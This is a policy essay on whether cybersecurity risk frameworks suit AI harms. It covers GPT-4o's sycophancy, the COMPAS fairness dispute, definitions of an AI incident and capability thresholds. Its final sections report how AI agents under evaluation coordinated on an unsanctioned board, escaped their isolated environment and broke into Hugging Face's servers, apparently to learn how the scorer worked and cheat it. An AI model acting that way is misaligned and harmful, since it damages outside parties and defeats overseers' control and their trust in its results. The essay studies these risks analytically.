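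NIST's risk assessment guide would have handled the update worse. An assessor might try to record it as an accidental threat source, but its range of effects would be rated very low on the most natural reading of the scale, because it didn't disable any of OpenAI's computing resources. The guide, like FIPS 199, also counts only harm that follows from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the update caused no such loss. Deleting every reference to attackers from the guide wouldn't remove that obstacle.

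OpenAI's process is better evidence for the original argument. The tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users and missed a harm that didn't involve any. But this is a weakness in an AI developer's practice, and adopting an AI-specific framework does not automatically fix it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the safety policies of leading AI developers lack explicit triggers for several kinds of harm, including serious psychological harm to vulnerable people from sustained use of a model. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

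OpenAI will have to keep running those tests because it retrains the model for each major update, whereas CrowdStrike could fix its mismatch once. Training pushes the model towards whatever the reward signals favour, so the same fault could return without anyone intending it. This is a little like threat shifting, although the training process has no intentions.

### Accident, misuse and structural harm

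People often divide AI risk into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system for a malicious purpose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says this division leaves a great deal out. The GPT-4o update was an accident. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails is misusing it, and security teams would recognise him as an adversary, even if he is a paying customer with a valid password.

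Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structural risk. An example in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a summary of their article, is that AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence. Suppose that AI made it easier for each of two rival states to find the other's missiles. Both might respond prudently by keeping their own missiles ready to launch at shorter notice, and both would then be in more danger than before. No system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one. The harm comes from the way the technology changes what it is sensible for each side to do. (NIST's "structural" threat sources have nothing to do with this. They are breakdowns of equipment and software.)

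Structural harm can be more mundane. Suppose five companies sell chatbots, and customers slightly prefer the ones that agree with them. Each company makes its chatbot a little more agreeable but stays within its own limits on sycophancy, and no single answer is dangerous. Millions of people may still end up taking advice from chatbots that rarely contradict them. A company that holds back can lose customers to the other four.

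The three categories often overlap. OpenAI's update was an accident, but the preference for agreeable answers that contributed to it is an incentive every chatbot company faces. Investigators should therefore use the categories as a reminder to look for malice, mistakes and bad incentives in each incident, and shouldn't spend long deciding which single category it belongs to.

Of the three, structural harm is the most serious problem for the cybersecurity precedent because it calls the form of the framework into question. In the chatbot example, all five companies could meet their own targets and the harm would still occur. Mengesha similarly argues that in an emergency, the plans that look best to each organisation may be incompatible or leave gaps when all of them respond at once. The paper proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would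 state in advance what they would do in given scenarios.

Cybersecurity has structural harms too. Each hospital and airline that bought Falcon reasonably chose a well-known product, but because so many chose it, one mistake stopped them all on the same day. NIST recognises a lack of diversity within an organisation's systems as a possible vulnerability, but a single hospital cannot diversify its whole sector. Governments deal with this partly through other institutions, such as the US agencies designated to bring together the owners and operators in each sector of critical infrastructure. The CSF has never been enough to deal with structural harm in cybersecurity either, so this limitation is not a difference between AI and cybersecurity.

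### Safety engineering and security engineering

If cybersecurity is a poor guide to harm without an attacker, safety engineering is an obvious alternative. Both disciplines analyse risks, limit what a system can do and add protective measures, but they have developed separate methods. Safety engineers typically start with a dangerous condition, such as unresponsive car brakes, and ask which failures could produce it, whereas security engineers start with an attacker and ask which weaknesses that attacker could exploit.

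This affects the arithmetic. Suppose that a reactor has two cooling pumps, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that both fail in the same year is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A safety engineer may find this acceptable. A security engineer will object that an attacker who knows how to disable one pump will probably disable the other as well, so the calculation doesn't cover sabotage. Independence can also fail without an attacker, for instance if both pumps have the same design flaw. AI models are prone to this. When OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic, every copy had the same fault, so running more copies would not have helped.

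In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) tried to join the two disciplines, starting from the observation that both exist to prevent losses. Their method focuses less on the threat that immediately causes a loss and more on the wider system that allowed a vulnerable state to arise. An analyst decides which losses matter, identifies the system states that could lead to them, and asks why the existing controls would fail to prevent those states. The analyst considers the identity of the threat last, and sometimes it hardly matters.

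The method works well for the CrowdStrike outage. If a disloyal employee had sent out the faulty pattern on purpose, the same computers would have crashed, and the same check on the length of the list would have prevented it. The method also suits the GPT-4o update, which an analyst can examine without having to find an unauthorised act. The loss to prevent is harm to someone who follows a chatbot's encouragement, and the dangerous state is a model that approves of whatever its user proposes. Several controls should have prevented this state, but the reward signals were out of balance, the tests before release did not cover sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled the testers' opinions.

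Leveson (2020) later argued for a single definition covering both safety and security, and for a wider view of security than protecting information and keeping intruders out. Practitioners have not settled how far to integrate the two. The Packt textbook passage *A unified versus integrated approach* calls it self-evident that keeping the disciplines apart is inefficient, but not obvious whether engineers should merge the methods completely or keep them separate and connect them.

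No one has shown that these methods work well for the most capable AI models, either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the application of system safety and hazard analysis to such models remains limited. A hazard analyst has to list dangerous conditions in advance, which is much easier for a car than for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so AI developers would be unwise to stop thinking about adversaries in order to concentrate on accidents.

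### What remains of the difference

The absence of an attacker separates AI risk from cybersecurity risk much less than it first appears to. NIST's security guidance covers causes other than attacks, and the CrowdStrike outage shows why security guidance should. Threat intelligence, attribution and intruder detection are little help when an approved system causes harm, but these are particular controls. An organisation can put a test for sycophancy under the same heading as a test for stolen passwords, so most of the remaining difference is in the content of the controls.

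An attack is usually recognizable as a problem because someone has done what the owner had forbidden. An outage is also easy to notice, even without an attacker. But the sycophantic model broke no rule that OpenAI's monitoring enforced, and users had rated it well, so OpenAI could not detect the problem until it had decided that pleasing people in this way was a failure. That decision was fairly easy because OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy. Such decisions are much harder when people disagree about what a model should do.

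## Who decides what counts as harm

One objection to the cybersecurity precedent is that AI harms, unlike security breaches, are a matter of values rather than fact. A company that catches a stranger copying its customer records does not need to debate whether this is bad. But people who examine a hiring program's rankings or a court's risk scores may agree on every number and still disagree about whether the program has harmed anyone. If this objection is right, a framework modelled on cybersecurity lacks a step in which somebody decides what counts as harm, because cybersecurity never needed one.

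### How a risk score can be both fair and unfair

Suppose a court uses a program to label defendants as high or low risk. Everyone agrees that 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A reoffended, and that 200 of the 1,000 in group B did. In both groups, 80% of the people labelled high risk reoffended, and the program wrongly labelled 20% of those who reoffended as low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
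| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffended, and had a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Did not reoffend, but had a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A was four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless person in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that gaps like this follow from a simple relation:

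FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high risk.

The relation comes from counting people. In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which in this example is one wrong label for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

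Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

Only the base rate differs between the two lines. If the base rates differ and the program makes some mistakes of this kind, it cannot have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate for both groups.

The court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. If the program still caught 160 reoffenders in group B but wrongly labelled 20% of the others as high-risk, it would make 160 wrong labels and 160 correct ones. A high-risk label would then mean an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B. Alternatively, the program could cut the false positive rate in group A to 5% and keep its PPV at 80%, but it would then catch only 100 of the 500 reoffenders in that group. The court can calculate what it would give up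 under each option, but it cannot settle the choice by arithmetic alone.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation based on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

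Northpointe replied that the ratings indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended. Overall, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these overall rates were so far apart, COMPAS could have had equal false positive rates and kept its ratings similarly predictive only by missing a much larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

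Neither side had made an arithmetic mistake. ProPublica asked how likely a defendant who would not reoffend was to be labeled wrongly, while Northpointe asked how far a judge could trust a label. Some of the disagreement was factual, because the data recorded new criminal charges rather than crimes. If the police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded base rates of reoffending were wrong too. But better crime data would have ended the argument only if they had shown that the true base rates were equal.

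In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court did not decide which measure of fairness was right.

Many AI harms are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that encourages a user to starve, or the hospital algorithm that passed over sicker patients once they knew what it was doing. The objection is strongest when an AI system divides something among people, such as jobs, loans or liberty, or when its output is speech.

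### The White House and NIST's list of harms

The US government does not think misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, or climate change belong in a list of AI risks, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan instructs NIST to remove them from the AI RMF. The plan's full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, puts this instruction in a section on free speech and American values. The section's aims are to keep government policy from interfering with free expression and to ensure that the AI the government buys reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

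White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a law firm's summary. NIST has taken longer than that to revise the AI RMF. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework under future work. In August 2026, the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still carried a notice that the revision was in progress. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to work on the old version. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile to help operators of critical infrastructure apply the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

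Supporters of the instruction can reasonably argue that a developer cannot manage misinformation as a risk without deciding which claims are false, and that a federal agency that recommends managing it comes close to recommending which lawful speech to suppress. Although the framework is voluntary, companies may find it hard to ignore a list of harms published by the government. Supporters can also argue that NIST, whose expertise is in measurement, is not an obvious body to settle political arguments, and that a shorter list both parties could accept might last longer than one that each new administration rewrites.

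The argument against the instruction is that deleting a subject from a framework is as much a value judgement as including it, and doesn't remove the harm. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong date for an election, they may miss it whether or not NIST's framework mentions the problem. The plan also still requires judgements about truth. It directs agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias", and an official will have to decide which systems qualify.

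People also disagree about who should take part in these decisions. GOVERN 3 in NIST's framework prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. The ACLU approved of the 2022 draft's emphasis on diverse decision-making but thought the draft did not go far enough. It wanted affected communities to make decisions alongside developers rather than merely be consulted. It also wanted people to be able to contest an AI system's decision, correct false information about themselves, and opt out without a penalty. These proposals would let people other than the developer argue that a system had done harm.

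The Department of Homeland Security has already revised its AI policy in line with the White House's approach. The version that took effect in September 2026 removes or edits earlier language about equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. The new version also lets one official, the department's chief AI officer, waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses.

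### Definitions of an AI incident

A company that wants to report an AI incident first needs to know what counts as one, and definitions differ considerably. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published one in 2024. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has its own. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes a working definition of an "AI-induced incident".

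| Definition | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| OECD | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights |
| AI Incident Database | Someone alleges a harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system |
| EU AI Act | An AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights |
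| California's SB 53 | A frontier model is involved in one of four listed events, most of which require injury, death or a catastrophe |
| Raunak and Cihon | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, possibly limited to certain kinds such as harm to national security and public safety |

Whether the hospital's algorithm counts as an incident depends on the definition. It would probably be one under the OECD's definition, because it affected the health of a group of people. It would also qualify for the AI Incident Database, which requires only an allegation. Under the EU's definition, a lawyer would have to show serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. California's law would not cover it, because the algorithm was not a frontier model. It would meet the broad form of Raunak and Cihon's definition, but might not if NIST limited that definition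 to national security and public safety.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a broader list at NIST, which includes discrimination, user error and opaqueness as unintentional AI failures. An organisation can tie discrimination to particular decisions, but opaqueness is a lasting property of a system, so it would be hard to say when an opaqueness incident began.

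NIST has found attacks on AI easier to define. Raunak and Cihon borrow their definition from a government cybersecurity playbook, which covers events that jeopardise, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of related systems and information. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering new incident-response guidance, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse and malfunction.

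Even the cybersecurity definition leaves out some malicious uses of AI. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation at the same workshop, Nelson (2026) distinguished cases where AI is the victim or target, which fit the definition, from cases where it is a deceiver, which do not. A criminal who clones an executive's voice and persuades a clerk to transfer money has used AI to do harm without compromising any AI system.

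These differences only partly support the claim that AI harm involves values, since some of them exist because the definitions serve different purposes. A public database can collect allegations because its readers can judge them for themselves, but a law that penalizes failure to report needs a narrower test.

### Whose rules make something a breach

Under US law, whether an event is a security incident depends on legal authority and policy as well as on what happened. 44 U.S.C. 3552 defines an "incident" as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority". The definition also covers an occurrence that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

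Both parts depend on somebody's rules. Suppose two employees each copy the same customer file to a laptop and take it home, the first with permission and the second without. The computers recorded identical events, but only the second employee caused an incident. If the company changes its policy the next day to let everyone take files home, the same act stops being a violation.

People also disagree about who has the authority to give permission. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences, including those of its buildings. Two testers entered a county courthouse at night, and the sheriff arrested them, even though they had a letter of authorisation. The county said the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following January.

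In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia police sergeant who had used his valid password to look up a licence plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal anti-hacking law, because he was entitled to use that database. Under a definition like the one in 44 U.S.C. 3552, however, the same undisputed conduct would still be an incident because it violated an acceptable use policy.

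The new US definition of a control incident also relies on the owner's rules. It depends on whether an AI agent compromised its operator's policies or controls, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. For some AI harms, then, the cybersecurity approach of judging harm by the owner's rules works with little change. It is much less useful when people object to the operator's own rules, as with COMPAS, where a court that adopted the tool had authorised every score it produced.

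### How serious an incident has to be

Cybersecurity specialists also argue about severity. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires certain organisations to report "substantial" incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and left CISA to say what "substantial" means. In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA counted an incident as substantial if it led to any of four results:

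- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operational systems and processes;
- disruption of the organisation's ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Industry groups objected that it was too broad, partly because disruption and access through a supplier did not have to be "substantial" or "serious" to count. Companies feared they would have to report many minor events while trying to deal with major ones. CISA wanted those reports because a small intrusion at one company may be the first sign of a campaign against many.

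The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, used a different test in the rule it adopted in July 2023. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies found this hard to judge. When Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had read some executives' emails, it used the section of the SEC's form meant for material incidents, but said it had not yet determined whether the attack was reasonably likely to have a material financial impact. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use a different section for incidents they had not determined to be material.

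The two tests can give different answers for the same event. If hackers shut down one small water plant that belongs to a huge company, the attack may be substantial for CISA because a town has no water, but immaterial for an investor because the plant earns almost nothing. CISA protects critical infrastructure and the SEC protects investors, so they have good reasons to count different harms. Forensic work on the plant's computers would not show which test is better.

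Security specialists therefore make value judgements too, but these arguments are mostly about how large a harm has to be before a company must report it. Everyone agrees that hackers should not have shut down the plant, whereas people in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about whether the unequal error rates were wrong.

### Occurrence, harm and benefit

People can disagree separately about whether an event occurred, whether it was harmful, and whether its benefits outweigh the harm. Contrasting facts with values conflates these three disagreements.

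People in cybersecurity largely agree on how to establish whether an event occurred. An organisation writes down who may do what, its systems keep records, and investigators compare the records with the rules. If the records are missing, the answer may be uncertain, but investigators still know what evidence would settle it. AI developers can do the same for a single event, such as a chatbot's reply to a particular user, but statistical harms are harder to establish. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital's algorithm only by comparing thousands of patients, because no single patient's file would have revealed it.

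By convention, cybersecurity teams treat unauthorised access as harmful in itself, so they can respond without first proving that anyone suffered. US state laws extend this convention to customers by requiring companies to notify people when an outsider obtains certain data about them, such as Social Security numbers. The convention is weaker in court. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the risk of identity theft is enough of an injury for data breach victims to sue before anyone has misused their data.

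Conventions can also help define what counts as harm from AI. In 1978 US agencies adopted guidelines for hiring tests that included the "four-fifths rule". If an employer selected 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates was 70%. Because this is below four-fifths, the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. A low ratio did not prove discrimination, but employers could use the rule to judge when they were likely to have to justify a test. But such a convention needs continued political support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law against policies that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent.

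Security teams rarely have to weigh an incident's harms against its benefits, because an incident such as a ransomware attack has no benefits for the hospital that suffers it. The hospital does have to weigh the cost and inconvenience of safeguards, but it can usually decide this for itself. There is much less agreement when weaker security would benefit somebody else. Police forces and technology companies have argued since the 1990s about whether encrypted products should give investigators a way in. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled the principle.

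With AI, the same authorised output often produces both harm and benefit. The same risk score may keep one defendant in jail wrongly and stop another from hurting someone. NIST's *Manage*, part of its online guidance on the AI RMF, describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice, and suggests that AI may be the wrong solution for some tasks. But NIST expects businesses, governments, academics and civil society to keep debating how to weigh the two. It acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts, because nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable.

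In cybersecurity, many questions about what counts as harm are settled because someone has the authority to decide them before an incident happens. An owner writes the access policy, a legislature says which leaks a company must disclose, and a regulator sets the threshold for reporting an incident. The form of the CSF allows the same approach for AI, since an organisation can set outcomes for fairness once it, a regulator or a court has chosen a measure. The method of assessing harm is harder to apply to AI. An assessor recording the impacts of COMPAS under MAP 5.1 of the AI RMF could not say how large the harm was, or even which group had suffered it, until somebody had chosen between ProPublica's measure of fairness and Northpointe's.

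## When the protected system is itself the danger

Some harms from AI involve no argument about values. People can agree that a model should not help someone start an epidemic without first choosing between measures of fairness. But such harms give another reason to doubt the cybersecurity precedent. A security framework protects an asset from outside threats, as when a bank guards its customer records against theft or alteration. If an AI model can help people build weapons or break into computers, its developer also has to protect the public from the model.

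NIST's cybersecurity advice on AI is mostly about protecting the asset's owner. In a presentation on its draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies the CSF to AI, NIST lists three focus areas: securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI. None of them is about protecting other people from the enterprise's own model.

### Three routes to harm

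A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it, or if the model exercised it without authorisation. It can lead to harm by three routes:

- theft, in which someone copies the model and uses it elsewhere;
- misuse, in which an authorised user asks the model for help with something harmful;
- uninstructed action, in which the model does something harmful that nobody told it to do.

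The CSF covers these routes unevenly:

| Route | CSF outcomes that help | What the developer still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | PR.AA-05 (limit access), PR.DS-01 (protect stored data), DE.CM-01 (monitor networks) | How strong the protection needs to be |
| Misuse | PR.AA-05, if it covers which customers can use which features | Which requests the model should refuse |
| Uninstructed action | PR.AA-05, DE.CM-09 (monitor software), RS.MI-01 (contain incidents) | What the model is able and inclined to do |

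Theft is the most familiar of the three. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. They are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model and can retrain it to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse. This is a loss of confidentiality, which security teams already work to prevent. Under FIPS 199, an assessor who knew that a stolen model could help someone kill people would correctly rate confidentiality high, because the standard counts harm to individuals outside the organisation.

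The CSF doesn't specify how strong the protection should be, though. A developer could reasonably claim to have achieved PR.DS-01 with safeguards that would stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) set out four ways to strengthen developers' security, ranging from self-regulation to mandatory government standards. They judge that only the mandatory standards would require enough security to defend against hostile states, and that these would also cost the industry most.

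Misuse is harder for the CSF to address because access controls determine who can use a system, and a paying customer is authorized to use it. One detection outcome, DE.CM-03, does cover monitoring of "personnel activity and technology usage". NIST's first example, as reproduced in csf.tools' *DE.CM-03*, is software that detects anomalous user behaviour to reduce insider threats. A developer could extend this to customers, but it would need to know which behaviour to look for, and a terrorist may ask the same question as a biology student, such as how a virus infects human cells.

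Sean McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, argues in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that misuse "maps to security in the presence of guardrails". If a developer has decided that its hosted model should not answer a request, and a user gets the model to answer it anyway, the user has defeated a control and the developer has a security incident. At the same NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon put misuse in a separate category from attacks on AI. Their examples include criminals using a model to help create a bioweapon and a state running hacking operations through several accounts.

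McGregor's approach is more useful to a security team because it gives the team a rule and the team can look for violations. But it works only if the developer has written the rule, and only while the developer hosts the model. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can remove the guardrails, and there is no security team to notice.

Security companies have faced a version of this problem with their own products. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that imitates an attacker so that organisations can test their defences, but criminals also use it for real attacks. Its vendor, Fortra, vets buyers, and in 2023 it joined Microsoft in obtaining a US court order against servers that hosted illegal copies. The industry therefore has some experience of keeping a dangerous product from the wrong customers, but criminals mostly use pirated copies, so much of the problem is theft.

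### EternalBlue and other dangerous assets

Security teams had to guard assets that were themselves dangerous before AI, although people who raise the objection sometimes claim that AI is the first. In 2017, for example, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) was leaked and then used in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

The NSA found a flaw in Windows file-sharing software and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. How the group got it has never become public. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands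 of appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

EternalBlue was worth protecting mainly because of what other people could do with it. Its theft deprived the NSA of a useful tool, but it also harmed outsiders, including patients in England whose operations were cancelled. The CSF's outcomes on access, stored data and monitoring still apply to a hacking tool as well as they apply to a payroll file, which is good evidence that a security framework can cover the theft of a dangerous asset.

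The US government also had a procedure for deciding whether to keep such assets. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials weigh the intelligence value of a secret flaw against the harm if somebody else finds it, then keep the flaw secret or tell the manufacturer. The CSF has no equivalent, because it starts from the assets an organisation has. The AI RMF comes closer, since its Manage function includes deciding whether to go ahead with a system.

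The NSA's EternalBlue exploit is a poor precedent for the misuse of AI. Its authorised users were the agency's own staff, working on approved operations, whereas an AI developer may sell access to millions of strangers.

WannaCry is not a precedent for a system acting without instructions, because it spread on its own only as its creators had programmed it to. The Morris worm of 1988 is a better candidate. Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote a program to spread quietly across the early internet, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it overwhelmed thousands of computers, doing far more harm than he intended. Still, each copy followed instructions that Morris had written, and other programmers could find the mistake by studying the code. The developer of an AI agent gives it a goal and the agent chooses the steps, so the harmful step may not appear in any code that someone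 could have checked.

Regulators outside computing have already had to protect the public from the assets they secure. The seven US security regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied include some for the nuclear and chemical industries. From 2007 to 2023, federal rules required chemical plants to guard substances that terrorists could release or steal to make weapons, and the rules covered computer security as well as physical security. Unlike those substances, an AI system could take a harmful action itself because doing so would help it finish a task.

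### Capability thresholds

A developer has to find out how dangerous a model is before deciding how to guard it. The leading companies explain how they do this in frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A company chooses a type of severe harm, such as biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to make that harm significantly more likely. It then tests each new model against this threshold. If the model reaches it, or the company cannot rule this out, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. These include security that protects the weights from thieves and measures that reduce misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

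The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), which reports the company's tests of the two models, provides a biological example. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A model below a particular threshold can therefore still be quite dangerous.

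OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the company's first launch of a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September the company had placed a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical. The generally available version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

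Like the levels in FIPS 199, these thresholds attach stronger controls to assets that could do more harm. An assessor can rate the sensitivity of medical records from their contents, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, which the developer has to discover by experiment. The CSF includes steps for listing an organisation's assets, the threats to them and their vulnerabilities, but none for testing whether an asset is a threat to others. The frontier safety frameworks are an attempt to fill this gap, although developers choose their own thresholds, judge their own results and have changed some of their commitments to pause.

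Testing a model's capabilities is itself risky. To find out the most a model can do, a developer has to test it with some of its safeguards off. OpenAI was doing this in July 2026 when its agents broke into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out the intrusion.

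According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main actor in the incident was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, they communicated with one another, got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

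Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, carried out a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

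The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the hidden answer illegitimately, but they had read that a correct answer might not be enough if the scorer detected how they got it. Greenblatt found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked and trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

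The investigators inferred these motives largely from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is better evidence of motive than investigators usually have about a human intruder, but it may not fully explain why a model acted as it did. The independent researchers also relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and their agreement with the company excluded questions about its safeguards and the full extent of the damage. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, also said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and one of his employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

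OpenAI accurately calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed", but human decisions contributed a good deal to them. OpenAI told the agents to hack a different target, gave them tasks that may have had no solution, and ran them with reduced safeguards. It also found that an earlier training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating.

The incident was not isolated. The Decoder describes a report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and believes the true number is over 80. Such incidents still appear to be rare as a share of all tests. One developer disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations,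 or about one in 23,500, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust.

### The insider-threat comparison

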